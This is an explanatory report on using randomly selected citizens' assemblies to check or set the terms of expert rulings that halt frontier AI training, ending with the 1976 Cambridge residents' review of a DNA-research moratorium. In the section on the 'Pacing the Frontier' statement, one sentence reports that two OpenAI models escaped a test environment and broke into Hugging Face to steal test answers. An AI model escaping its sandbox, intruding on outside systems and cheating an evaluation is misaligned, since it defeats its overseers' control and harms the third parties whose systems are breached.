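# Citizens' assemblies as a democratic check on expert rulings to halt AI training

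## Expert halt rulings and randomly selected citizen panels

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually between about 50 and 200, chosen by lot to study and debate a public question over several sessions and then make recommendations. British Columbia held the first in 2004, on electoral reform. Proposals made in 2026 would give randomly selected citizens a say over the pace of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Their say would matter most when a panel of scientists concludes that a system has become too dangerous to keep training. The scientists will know far more than the citizens about what the system can do, but it is less obvious that they know better how much danger a society should accept. Whether a citizens' panel would make such a decision more legitimate, or mainly slower, depends on what the decision involves and when the citizens take part.

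### What a halt ruling would be

A halt trigger is a capability or level of risk, fixed in advance, at which training must stop. A halt ruling is a finding by an authorised expert body that a system has reached that trigger. Evaluators first test the model, for instance on whether it can discover software vulnerabilities or help someone develop a biological weapon. The expert body compares the results with the trigger, and if they meet it the developer stops training. Alaga and Schuett, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, described an early version in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, a developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would pause the training and release of that model and similar ones. Other developers, once notified, would pause similar work, and nobody would resume until investigators had analysed the danger and the model had met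 a safety threshold. The scheme had four versions, based on public pressure, a contract among developers, a shared auditor or law. Alaga and Schuett did not say where the danger threshold should lie, though they thought it among the most important and difficult parts of the idea. Companies then set their own policies instead of coordinating. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable, and 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would define such thresholds too, according to Raman, Madkour and colleagues in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the safety frameworks that twelve developers had published by then. On commitments to halt development when safeguards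 fall short, the best four scored 50%. There was still no common standard in January 2026, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

A ruling to halt AI training combines a finding of fact with a value judgement. Testing and risk modelling can estimate, if only roughly, what a model can do and how likely someone is to do harm with it, but they cannot determine how much of that risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the general form of a risk threshold: an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. Evaluators can estimate the increase, but no test can determine X or Y. Developers have chosen very different numbers. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths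 or a billion dollars of damage, while OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and did not say what probability of such a harm would be too high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that in American aviation the regulator, rather than the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. That regulator answers to an elected government. A panel of scientists that chose X and Y itself would be deciding what other people must endure or give up, and those people could not vote it out. The factual finding also depends partly on values, because how much evidence a panel wants before it rules depends on whether it fears a missed danger more than a needless halt.

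Specialists in the field mostly reject letting developers alone set thresholds for advanced AI. In autumn 2024 Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 specialists, largely from the OECD's network of AI experts, to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. Having AI companies alone set thresholds scored −1.43, and governments alone −0.42. Panels of stakeholders scored +1.08, but these would seat representatives of governments, companies, academia, civil society and affected people, and the survey did not offer the option of a panel chosen by lot. Input from the public scored +0.66, well below input from academic institutions (+1.43) and AI companies (+1.12). Some respondents doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. Raman and colleagues hold that industry cannot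 settle risk tolerance by itself, partly because damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic for a poor one. They cite an earlier expert survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), in which 51 to 78% of respondents agreed that third parties should set such thresholds, although third parties need not be citizens.

The 2024 survey of thresholds also revealed a problem for anyone who wants citizens to write the trigger. Respondents were fairly supportive of pausing when a model crosses a red line, meaning a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards (+1.27). They were evenly balanced (0.00) on a strict rule against deploying systems over a risk threshold, mainly because current methods of estimating risk are unreliable. Yet lay people can most readily form a view on triggers stated in terms of risk, such as the probability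 of a given number of deaths or dollars lost. The triggers that experts trust most are stated in terms of capabilities, so the judgement about acceptable harm is only implicit in a technical specification.

### How a mini-public works

A citizens' assembly is one kind of mini-public, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgement. Organisers usually draw names at random from the electoral roll or a similar list and ask who would be willing to serve. They then draw again from the volunteers, adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. This procedure is called a civic lottery, and the adjustment can give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose that 500 people volunteer for 100 seats, and that people under thirty make up a fifth of the population but only a tenth of the volunteers.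 Fifty young volunteers then compete for 20 seats and 450 older ones for 80, so a young volunteer has a 40% chance of a seat and an older one about 18%. Escobar and Elstub, in *Forms of Mini-Publics*, base the legitimacy of the process on everyone's equal chance of selection, but they grant that assemblies are not strictly random samples, because the final draw includes only people who have expressed an interest. Organisers can adjust the draw for age, but they cannot so easily correct for whatever makes some people of every age willing to spend several weekends discussing AI.

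Members are paid for their time and given a briefing pack that a stewarding committee has checked for balance. They then hear and question specialists, officials and advocates, and in some designs they choose the witnesses from a list. For a halt ruling, the witnesses would presumably include the evaluators, the developer and any scientists who disagreed with the finding. The members then talk in small groups, with facilitators who try to stop a few confident members from dominating. Finally they vote or agree on a common text, and produce a report that gives their reasons. The authority that commissioned the report normally decides what to do with it. Members do not choose who frames the question or who appoints the committee, and those people can steer a panel without anyone on it noticing.

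Mini-publics differ in size, duration and output. The citizens' jury, which Ned Crosby's Jefferson Center introduced in the United States in 1971, seats roughly 12 to 25 people for two to five days and ends in a collective recommendation. Citizens' assemblies are larger and run longer. The early ones that Escobar and Elstub describe typically had 100 to 160 members and could last for months or even a year. In James Fishkin's deliberative poll, which dates from 1988, organisers survey a sample of 130 to 500 people, give them balanced information and a chance to discuss it and question experts, and then survey them again. The participants need not agree. A deliberative poll could show what share of an informed public would accept a given level of risk, but somebody would still have to turn that share into a trigger for a halt.

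Panel size can strongly affect whether a verdict matches public opinion. If 60% of the public supported a halt, and members simply voted the opinion they arrived with, a randomly drawn jury of 15 would produce a majority against the halt about 21% of the time. For an assembly of 150, the figure is around 0.5%. These are not forecasts, because deliberation changes minds, but they suggest that small panels, which are the quickest kind, are also the most dependent on who happens to be drawn.

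### Where citizens could enter

A citizen panel is supposed to add legitimacy to an expert ruling, and the word has two senses. Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people think that a decision-maker had the right to decide, and accept the decision even when they dislike it. Surveys and experiments can measure it. Normative legitimacy is whether a body has a justified claim to decide, whatever people think of it, which is a matter for argument. A well-publicised assembly might win over the public even if its organisers had rigged the evidence, and the public might ignore a scrupulous one that had an excellent claim to decide. Escobar and Elstub appeal to both senses. They point to equal chances of selection, which bear on the claim to decide, and to their own research, which suggests that people may accept an outcome they opposed if they trust the process behind it. But the people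 in that research had sat on mini-publics, whereas a halt would need acceptance from millions who had not, and from a company with a great deal of money at stake.

A panel could act at four points: before any ruling, by fixing the trigger; at the ruling, by ratifying it; after the ruling, by reviewing it; and at the end, by deciding when to lift the halt. Fixing the trigger comes closest to isolating the value question, and no developer is waiting for the answer partway through a training run. But one assembly would not settle the trigger for good. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues strongly favoured "future-proof" thresholds (+1.47), defined there as thresholds that regulators or developers update often, and a panel that met once could hardly supply those.

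Ratification means that a ruling takes effect, or stays in effect, only if a second body approves it. If training continues until the citizens approve the halt, each day of deliberation prolongs the danger that the experts have identified. If the halt begins at once and lapses unless the citizens confirm it by a deadline, the developer bears the burden of waiting. Either way, ratification at short notice would probably require a standing panel, a permanent mini-public with rotating members. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a comparable arrangement for expert reports. Scientists would draft an annual report on AI, and a council of 40 member states would approve it and could change its wording by a two-thirds majority. Although this is a check by governments on a document rather than by citizens on a halt, citizen ratification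 would share the risk that the second body may change the factual findings as well as the value judgments.

Reviewing a ruling after it is made avoids the timing problem, because the ruling stands while the panel examines it. Citizens could ask whether the experts applied the trigger as written, whether they passed over contrary evidence, and whether the trigger still looks sensible now that it has halted training. But the panel can only undo or endorse a halt after the developer has already suffered some of the losses.

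Lifting a halt receives less attention than imposing one, although Alaga and Schuett regard the two thresholds as "two sides of the same coin" and suggest that the bar for resuming might be higher. They consider developers, an auditor, an industry body, a multi-stakeholder organisation and a regulator as possible judges of when to resume. By this stage experts can describe what the repairs have achieved, but someone must still decide whether the system's potential benefits justify the remaining risk. The pressure on a panel would also be different, because delay would now prolong the halt instead of allowing training to continue, and the developer may be losing millions or even billions of dollars in revenue.

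### Who can stop frontier training in December 2026

The power to stop a training run still rests mostly with developers, each acting under a framework that it wrote and can revise. Stelling and colleagues found that these frameworks often leave unclear who makes the final decision, and that even provisions for a pause tend to use wording such as "may consider". Public authorities have more power over release than over training. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the market.

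In the United States, practice differs from the written rules. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for advanced models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The law firm Fenwick, in its guide *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, interprets the order as giving the government no authority to delay or block a release. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos, and the company withdrew its two most advanced models until 1 July. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute in Washington, calls the result a de facto licensing regime. The US government seems to have shown that it can hold back a release with no published halt trigger, using a power that Congress did not design for the purpose.

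Several bills before Congress would give the government a dedicated power to stop dangerous AI models. One, reported in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order risky models to be shut down or restricted (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The July version of the FRONTIER Act went further and would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend training itself. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. By early December, the proposals included a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None of these bills is law. The White House's Super Intelligence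 Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Citizens chosen by lot appear to have no formal role in any of this. The bills give the decision to a regulator or a cabinet secretary, and the executive order assigns it to no one. Stelling and colleagues checked the twelve company frameworks for any process of seeking outside guidance, including from the public, on how much risk to tolerate, and almost all scored zero. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning research literature and industry forums.

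## Proposals of 2026 to let citizens set the pace of frontier AI

In 2026 several writers proposed giving citizens chosen by lot a formal role in decisions about frontier AI. By then, people who build the most capable systems had begun to say publicly that they might need to slow down and that no company could do it alone.

### The companies ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said that they "don't want a pause" but want the option of slowing down later (Nolan,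 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. The signatories included chief scientists and company founders, but only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count in Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories did not say who should decide when to slow down. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote separately that democratic processes, not individual labs, should set the pace of progress. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI,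 complained that the wording played down the danger of extinction.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and promised that the evaluators could publish their findings without its editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same pledge about evaluators within hours.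 On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

None of this amounts to a ruling to halt training. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He says explicitly that it does not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic would stop if the company itself came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

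The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. By mid-October Anthropic had begun giving access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the requirements for the job and rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. However, in November METR estimated that Anthropic's AI development was moving about twice as fast as the year before, an awkward finding for a company whose chief executive was calling for slower progress. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) brought the estimate to a wide audience.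 This suggests that an evaluator that depends on a company for access can still publish unwelcome results, though rivals have to consider what it would do if the results were much worse.

### Landemore and Tang's stag hunt

That doubt is central to the most direct proposal for citizen control, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), published on 23 September. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale who works on citizens' assemblies, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. They argue that the chief executives cannot end the race simply by agreeing that it is too fast. They describe American companies racing each other inside a larger race between the United States and China. The two races are linked because the usual argument against restraining the companies is that China would then win.

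Landemore and Tang think that such a race is a stag hunt, though many people regard it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, and goes after the hare only after losing confidence in the others. In AI, the stag is a period of slower progress long enough to make the systems safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can gain by racing on.

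An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pace or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, and B's values mirror them.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 10 | 0 |
| **A races** | 7 | 4 |

If A is sure that B will pace, A should pace too, because 10 is more than 7. If A is sure that B will race, A should race, because 4 is more than 0. Both outcomes are stable, so racing can persist even though both developers would prefer to pace together. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pacing. A's expected payoff is 10*p* from pacing and 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*, from racing. Pacing is the better choice only when *p* is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. At 50%, A expects 5 from pacing and 5.5 from racing, so it races even though it has no hostility toward B.

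Landemore and Tang conclude that the solution is assurance, which consists of verification and a witness whom all parties believe, and that no single world authority has to control AI. Verification can help even a developer that remains fairly suspicious. If A would discover B's racing early enough to recover part of the lost ground, and end with 3 instead of 0, A needs to be only 25% confident in B for pacing to be the better choice.

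In the same example, it matters who employs the evaluator. Suppose A is initially 50% confident that B is pacing, and an evaluator then reports that it is. If the evaluator would give that report 90% of the time when B is pacing and 10% of the time when B is racing, A should now be 90% confident, and should pace. But suppose A believes that an evaluator working at B's invitation would give the same report 80% of the time even if B were racing. The report then raises A's confidence only to about 53%, still below the 57% A needs to pace, so A races. This can happen even if the evaluator is honest, because the calculation depends only on what A believes. Landemore and Tang therefore hold that evaluators engaged by the labs, and applying risk thresholds that the labs themselves define, "cannot reassure a rival, let alone a rival government". They want a citizens' assembly that represents the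 diversity of humanity and is independent of both frontier labs and national governments.

The argument depends on A valuing a shared slowdown more than racing alone. If racing alone were worth 12 to A instead of the 7 in the table, A would race even when certain that B was pacing. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and no witness, however credible, could change the result. Landemore and Tang think that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead, because the race might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump appears to value the lead more highly. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes him as saying in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Anthropic accelerated during its own campaign for pacing, but this does not show which outcome it values more, because a company that did not trust its rivals would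 race in either game.

The two sides also do not start level. Amodei wants a coordinated slowdown that preserves the American lead, with export controls on China kept in place. A country in second place might well value such a slowdown at 6 instead of 10, because it would remain second. If racing past a slower rival is worth 7 to that country, it faces a prisoner's dilemma while the leader faces a stag hunt. Assurance would persuade only the leader, and the other side would need better terms before a witness could help.

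Even if the race is a stag hunt, it is not obvious that the witness should be an assembly of ordinary people, since inspectors answerable to neutral states could also be independent of the labs. The advantage of a lottery is that neither Washington nor Beijing would choose the members, though somebody would still have to run the draw, and a government could obstruct it within its own borders. Citizens could not inspect a training run themselves and would have to rely on evaluators for verification. But they could define the risk thresholds, the other task that Landemore and Tang object to leaving with the labs. The assembly would then set the terms of halt rulings, and experts would still decide whether a system had met them.

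Those terms might be quite detailed. Two days before the essay appeared, Tang told a Japanese television programme that not everything needs to slow down. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang says translation tools are known to be safe and should keep accelerating, while computing power meant for systems that nobody yet understands should go to safer uses. On this view, citizens would have to decide which kinds of system deserve caution as well as choose a speed. Deciding which systems belong to those kinds is partly a technical matter.

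### Landemore's three tiers

A month earlier, Landemore had published a plan for consulting the world about AI, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026). Landemore, Sorota and Tang had already made the case for governing AI through randomly selected citizens in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Landemore still prefers a global citizens' assembly that meets in person after deliberations in as many countries as possible. But that would take years, and she thinks there may not be enough time, so she divides the process into three tiers and puts the fastest first.

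In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. The models would combine the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months. Landemore chooses this format because the infrastructure already exists. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google and Meta report similar numbers for their assistants. In the second tier, people would deliberate online with AI facilitators and correct the reasons the models had supplied. The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and then a global assembly, for which she considers the United Nations the natural convener. If time ran out before the slower tiers could take over, the world would at least have the first draft.

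Landemore acknowledges that the people who answer in the first tier may be unrepresentative, and that the models that summarise their answers are not neutral. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that AI models often show more extreme values than the average respondent in any of 88 countries. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions instead of discarding them.

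Having many participants does little to make a survey of chatbot users representative of the world. A billion users are about an eighth of humanity. If 60% of them but only 40% of everyone else supported some limit on AI, a consultation of users would find 60% support, when the true figure for the world was 42.5%. Consulting more users would not reduce this error. A random sample of only 150 people from the whole world would usually come within about eight percentage points of the true figure. Some people invited to an assembly will refuse, which can also introduce error, but a small lottery could still measure world opinion more accurately than a very large chatbot survey.

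The August plan also fits poorly with the September essay. In August Landemore suggested that the heads of AI companies might be best placed to run a global deliberation, and appealed to Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. In September she and Tang argued that evaluators engaged by the labs cannot reassure a rival government. If that is right, a draft constitution that American companies collected and summarised with their own models would hardly reassure the Chinese government. Landemore expects the UN to keep the companies from ending up owning a process they started, but in her plan the UN joins only at the last tier, which might never happen.

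The citizens in this plan would write principles. The concluding assembly could "ratify, amend or supersede" the results of the earlier tiers, but these would be drafts by other citizens, not rulings by experts. The finished constitution would have roughly the force of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke but no court can enforce. Landemore suggests that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips, which would give the principles some practical support. The most useful product for a halt ruling would be the list of things that AI should never be allowed to do. An expert body could turn a prohibition on that list into a capability test and use it to trigger a halt. Designing the test would take a good deal of judgement, however, and Landemore assigns no second body to check it.

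Other campaigns would give citizens either more or less power. One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for assemblies with "real authority to set binding goals and constraints", so any prohibition they issued would have to be obeyed. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants to make citizen deliberation central to international AI governance, which mainly means having citizens heard where governments negotiate.

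### Which decisions suit an assembly

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026), posted on an internet forum on 5 August, sets out the clearest division of labour. Xiyue separates four tasks and asks which an assembly could do well. Xiyue argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, because these decisions need reflection and seldom depend on diagnosing a technical incident. Specialists should do the diagnosis, because it has to be quick, requires knowledge that assembly members usually lack, and involves details that could be dangerous to share with them.

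An emergency response falls in between. Xiyue would have officials choose it within limits that an assembly had set beforehand. For a halt, this might mean that citizens decide how long a regulator may stop training on its own authority and how strong the evidence must be. The limit on evidence is especially important because it would leave the expert panel less freedom to decide how much is enough. No assembly can foresee every emergency, so officials would have to interpret the limits when a case did not fit them.

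The fourth task is to review afterwards whether the institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue considers this a natural job for an assembly, since members would be applying norms that citizens had already agreed. But if the ruling rested on evidence that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the details may be just as dangerous to share six months later. That danger is also one of the reasons for keeping citizens out of the diagnosis. A review panel that saw only a summary could judge whether the experts had followed the procedure, but not easily whether they had disregarded contrary evidence, which a sceptical developer would most want to know.

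Xiyue's post makes a short argument and reports no trial of the idea, but it answers the practical question about halt rulings more directly than the longer essays do. Citizens would set the terms of a ruling and review it later, with no vote in between.

### A council that chooses between drafts

The most detailed institution proposed is the People's AI Constitution Council in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), which would choose the documents that shape how models behave but would have no role in halting training. Anthropic and other developers train their models on such documents, often called constitutions, and no democratic body helps write them. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, doubts that Congress could do the council's job, because a large share of the public would reject whatever it decided.

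The council would have 100 members, drawn at random to form a representative sample of the United States, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three constitutions from candidates submitted by frontier labs, research organisations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would analyse the candidates and check that none posed undue risks. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models to follow one of the three. Other companies could ignore them, but Frazier expects that few would give up federal business and that private customers would come to prefer the same standard.

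Unlike most advisory assemblies' recommendations, the citizens' choice would thus have real consequences, even without a new prohibition. But it would do little to stop a dangerous training run, because a developer could give up federal contracts and continue. A developer that believed it was close to a decisive lead might readily accept that loss.

Two features of the design would still be useful for halt triggers. First, citizens choose between finished drafts. If experts wrote several complete triggers in terms of capabilities and explained how much risk each would allow, citizens could choose the level of risk without writing the specification. Second, the council continues to exist, so CAISI could reconvene it when new capabilities made a constitution outdated. Its decisions could therefore keep up with the technology better than those of a one-off assembly.

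However, the arrangement gives CAISI considerable influence. It would analyse the candidates and probably compile and vet the briefing material, and it could call the members back with sample amendments of its own. If every draft reflected the agency's idea of reasonable risk, the members could vote freely and still change very little. Public submissions offer some protection, because they let outsiders propose an option that neither the agency nor the companies wanted.

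### Public consent before development resumes

An older document comes closer to giving the public a veto. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted the ban to last until there was both broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

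The ban would stay in place unless scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it. The public could therefore delay the end of the ban but could not lift it alone. Such a delay would postpone the technology's benefits, but it would not let dangerous training continue.

The statement did not define buy-in or name a body to judge it. Opinion polls would be the simplest measure. Hendrix collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, which probably explains part of the spread, but it would be hard to call any of these results strong buy-in for going faster. The results are weaker evidence of what people would accept after hearing that scientists considered a system safe, because nobody asked respondents that. A deliberative poll could put the question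 to a sample of people who had heard the evidence, and an assembly could also say which conditions would win its consent. Someone would still have to decide whether 55% support was "strong", and the campaigners and the companies would probably disagree.

### No proposal for ratifying individual rulings

None of these proposals would have citizens ratify halt rulings case by case. The 2025 statement has the right structure, with public approval added to expert judgement, but it concerns a single decision on whether to permit a whole technology. Landemore's global assembly would ratify principles, and Frazier's council would choose among constitutions. Landemore and Tang argue for an independent witness to give rivals confidence in a shared pace, which does not require a second vote on each finding. Xiyue considers the moment of decision directly and leaves the choice to specialists and officials.

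The omission is understandable, because a citizens' panel asked to confirm a ruling would need to see evidence that may be too dangerous to circulate, and would have to reach a verdict while the delay harmed a developer or the public. But if citizens only set the terms, the expert body can interpret them in ways the citizens didn't intend. For example, a trigger that refers to "substantial" help with a cyberattack leaves the experts to decide what counts as substantial, and under most of these proposals citizens would not review that decision. Only Xiyue has citizens later review how the experts and officials used their power.

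## Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77: residents review a halt to DNA research

Ordinary residents have reviewed a halt to research at least once. In July 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. Scientists put this DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied, and nobody yet knew whether such bacteria could cause disease if they escaped. A board of residents spent that autumn assessing whether the experiments were safe enough to resume.

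### Why the council stopped the experiments

Biologists had raised the danger themselves. In 1974 many of them agreed to put off some experiments, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, in California, concluded that research could continue under safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued those rules on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment for laboratories, from P1, with the fewest barriers against escape, to P4, with the most. They also set levels of biological containment. One of these, EK2, required scientists to use a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory.

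Harvard planned to convert two rooms into a P3 laboratory. Several of its biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the dispute from a local weekly. Vellucci had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025) quotes a 1977 interview in which the mayor admitted playing up comparisons with Frankenstein to get press attention.

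At the first council hearing, on the day the NIH issued its rules, Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA work. Mark Ptashne, the Harvard biologist behind the new laboratory, replied that this would stop low-risk experiments too. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to *Current Opinion*, a 1976 account by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who opposed the research. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), by the historian Robin Scheffler, describes the halt as covering all recombinant DNA work. The narrower version seems more likely, because the city asked its board of residents to consider only P3 research.

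The council passed the halt by a single vote, two weeks after the NIH had decided that scientists could do P3 experiments under its rules. The residents would therefore be reviewing a political decision that overrode the experts.

### Choosing the board

James Sullivan, the city manager, appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board on 6 August. In the City of Cambridge's 1976 letter announcing it, Sullivan said he had rejected two other designs. The first was a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, where he expected the two sides to try to win over the neutral members. The second was a board of scientists, which he thought would be hard to fill because scientists disagreed about the hazards and few knowledgeable ones had an open mind. He also shared residents' worry about letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest. He therefore asked people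 "from different walks of life" to serve.

Nine people agreed to serve on the board. The city's health commissioner, Francis Comunale, became chairman. The other members included Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor; a former councillor; a structural engineer; a doctor certified in infectious diseases; a public health nurse; and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors. Another member was Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science whom Scheffler describes as aligned with Science for the People. By January, Hayes was chairman and the board had eight members, according to Dalton's student newspaper report, *DNA, Eventually*.

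Cambridge Day, a local news outlet, points out that none of the board's members had done biological research. But they were hardly a cross-section of the city, since several came from health care and two had sat on the council. A civic lottery would almost never produce that mix. Sullivan also chose every member himself, so a suspicious resident had to trust his judgement as well as the board's.

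Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might have "any adverse effect on public health" in Cambridge. The members were to examine the NIH rules, containment methods, compliance monitoring and plans for accidents such as fires. They could ask the universities for laboratory designs and reports from internal safety committees, and could hire scientific consultants if Sullivan approved. The board could only advise the health commissioner, who would report to the council.

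### A hundred hours of work

The board met twice a week for about four months. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Witnesses had about two hours each on average, enough time for a prepared statement and questions. The board ran the proceedings much like a jury trial and cross-examined experts for and against the research.

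Scheffler reports that this "citizens' court" wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. That put the burden of proof on the scientists who wanted to proceed, which was a value judgement. The members can't have applied the standard very literally, because Ptashne called the danger purely hypothetical and nobody could have proved that every hypothetical danger was absent. The board seems to have asked whether the safeguards were strong enough to make up for what the scientists did not know.

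Because the experts disagreed in public, members could put one scientist's objections to another rather than having to think of every objection themselves. But the sides were unevenly matched. Researchers at Harvard and MIT ran a public campaign for their work, with street stalls and laboratory visits for council representatives. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument, and the existing data supported them. It is hard to tell how much each advantage contributed to the verdict.

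### The verdict

The board sent its report to the health commissioner on 21 December 1976, and the council received it on 5 January. The members unanimously agreed that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH rules if the universities added some safeguards. The most important was to use bacteria of at least the EK2 standard in every P3 experiment. The universities would also have to train all laboratory staff, test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect whether experimental bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city. Each university's safety committee would need at least one community member with no ties to the institution.

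Hayes told the student newspaper that the board's members had taken their additional safeguards from other groups' reports. The EK2 requirement came from a University of Michigan study, which had recommended it for all four levels of laboratory before the university's regents limited it to P3 and P4 to save money. The Cambridge board adopted it because members expected that some experiments then requiring P4 would later move down to P3, and they wanted a second barrier in place when that happened. Lay people had reviewed precautions designed by specialists and decided how much caution they wanted, much as Frazier's proposed council would choose between finished drafts.

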